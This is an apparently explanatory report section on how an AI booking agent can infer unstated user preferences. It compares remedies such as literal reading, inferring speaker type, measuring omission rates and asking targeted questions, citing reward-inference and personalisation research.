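The table shows how confident the agent would be, with each remedy, that the customer left out nothing important. The true omission rate is still 40%, so without any further information the right answer is 40%.

| Remedy | Error it mainly addresses | Confidence that nothing important is missing |
|---|---|---|
| None (agent assumes 5% omission) | | 89% |
| Literal reading | Reading too much into wording or silence | 12% |
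| Inferring the type of speaker | Treating habits as evidence | 89% or 19%, depending on the speaker |
| Measuring the omission rate | Assuming too few omissions | 40% |
| Asking about five of the features | Not knowing what this customer wants | 50% |

**Literal reading.** The literal listener in *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* learns nothing from silence. Each of the twenty features stays at 10%, so the agent is 12% sure that nothing is missing. This is too cautious, but closer to the truth than 89%. Literal reading also prevents the mistake about the suitcase, because the agent orders it without inferring anything about the customer's tastes. However, the agent also ignores real evidence, such as a customer's repeated choice of the word "JetBlue". Milli and Dragan's theorem also supports caution, because treating a teacher as someone who isn't teaching is never worse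 than the reverse.

**Inferring the type of speaker.** Suppose half of all customers are thorough and omit important features 5% of the time, while the other half are careless and omit them 75% of the time, for an average of 40%. An agent that knows a customer's type should be 89% sure that a thorough customer left out nothing important, but only 19% sure of this for a careless one. *Human irrationality* (2021) supports inferring the speaker's type. It simulated people who chose irrationally in various ways, and found that assuming the wrong kind of irrationality hurt the learner far more than facing one known kind rather than another. Inferring a guide's horizon also worked well in the mushroom game. But a customer who mentions little may be careless or easy-going, so the agent needs other evidence of the customer's type, such as complaints about earlier bookings.

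Researchers can measure omission rates by assigning preferences to speakers, and the measurement doesn't have to be exact. An agent that assumed a rate of 30% when the true rate was 40% would be 50% sure that nothing was missing, which is far better than 89%.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked whether better models of people always lead to better inferences about what they want. They proved that a tiny error in the model can cause a huge error in the inferred values, if an adversary chooses exactly where the model is wrong. Under milder conditions, they also proved a reassuring bound:

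$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \le \frac{2}{c_0}\;\mathbb{E}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \,\|\, \tilde\pi)$$

The left side is the average squared difference between the inferred weights $\tilde\theta$ and the true weights $\theta^*$. On the right, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the assumed model of behaviour $\tilde\pi$ is from the real behaviour $\pi^*$. Halving this divergence halves the bound. The constant $c_0$ is larger when a person's behaviour depends more sharply on their values.

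The bound requires $c_0$ to be greater than zero. This condition fails if someone would never mention quiet rooms however much they cared about them, because their words then don't depend on that weight. Hong and colleagues also assume that enough data would identify the true weights, so their result doesn't resolve the ambiguity between values and lapses. The result supports measuring how often people omit what matters to them in settings where they sometimes mention it, provided that the measured rate comes from a similar setting.

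By asking questions, the agent can learn what this particular customer wants, which it can't learn from an average omission rate. If it asks about five of the twenty features at random and gets accurate answers, the chance that something important is still hidden falls only from 60% to 50%. It should therefore ask first about the features that would do the most harm if neglected.

In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) had a robot choose its questions by identifying which features people had taught it poorly. The robot keeps what it learned about well-taught features, starts afresh on poorly taught ones, and gives almost no weight to those a language model classifies as irrelevant. It then asks the person to choose between two movements that differ in the poorly taught features. In simulations, this gave 13% more reward than a standard method after five questions and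 11% more after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions in one setting.

A study with 12 people also found significant gains, both from this method and from telling people which feature to focus on. But the researchers gave the robot the correct list of neglected features, so the study didn't test whether it could find them by itself. In the simulations, the robot sometimes mistook a well-taught feature for a neglected one and discarded useful information. The opposite mistake could be worse, because if the language model judges an important feature irrelevant, the robot will be confident that it doesn't matter and have little reason to ask about it.

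Focusing on one feature also has a drawback. When simulated people answered only with the neglected feature in mind, the robot quickly learned about that feature but didn't learn how to balance it against the others, and it sometimes performed worse as the questions continued. One participant wasn't sure how much to prioritise the named feature. Similarly, a customer asked "Would you like a quiet room?" may say yes without being willing to pay for one. The agent would learn more by asking "Would you pay £20 more for a quiet room?" Even then, it has to assume that the customer knows the answer and gives it honestly.

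### When the ranking would reverse

Omissions do less harm if the agent leaves unmentioned things alone. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed that if an agent can hold every unmentioned attribute constant, any gain on its stated goal is a real gain. A booking agent could repeat the customer's last successful trip and change only what the new request mentions. Forgetting to ask for a quiet room would do no harm if the last room was quiet, and a misread mention of JetBlue could become the bigger problem. But new customers have no earlier trip to copy, and an agent can seldom keep everything else unchanged.

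Regular correction also helps. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that a person can keep improving the outcome by updating the robot's goal, as long as the robot doesn't waste resources or change things too quickly for the person to respond. Without a limit on waste, switching the robot off immediately is the safest choice in the worst case.

Redundancy matters more when an assistant remembers everything. A user may mention hundreds of details over a year, and the assistant can apply each one repeatedly. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) calls over-personalisation a central challenge for such assistants, which may remember the right thing but use it too often or in the wrong context. In a test case from *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026), a user who has mentioned losing sleep as a new parent asks what a balance sheet shows. The paper describes models that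 add such details to neutral explanations or turn the explanations into personal advice.

An assistant can also give a true preference too much weight. *PersEvalBench* (2026) describes a user with severe social anxiety who needs private, one-to-one sessions and once added she would prefer a female practitioner if possible. When she urgently needs a dermatologist, the assistant puts the practitioner's gender first. Cases like these show how such errors happen, but researchers chose them to test models, so we can't use them to estimate how common the errors are.

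The ranking would also change if customers filled in a form that listed every feature, because they would omit very little. Egocentric wording could become the main problem if the customer and the agent often saw different lists, for instance because a website personalised its results. The simplest remedy would then be to give the agent the customer's list.
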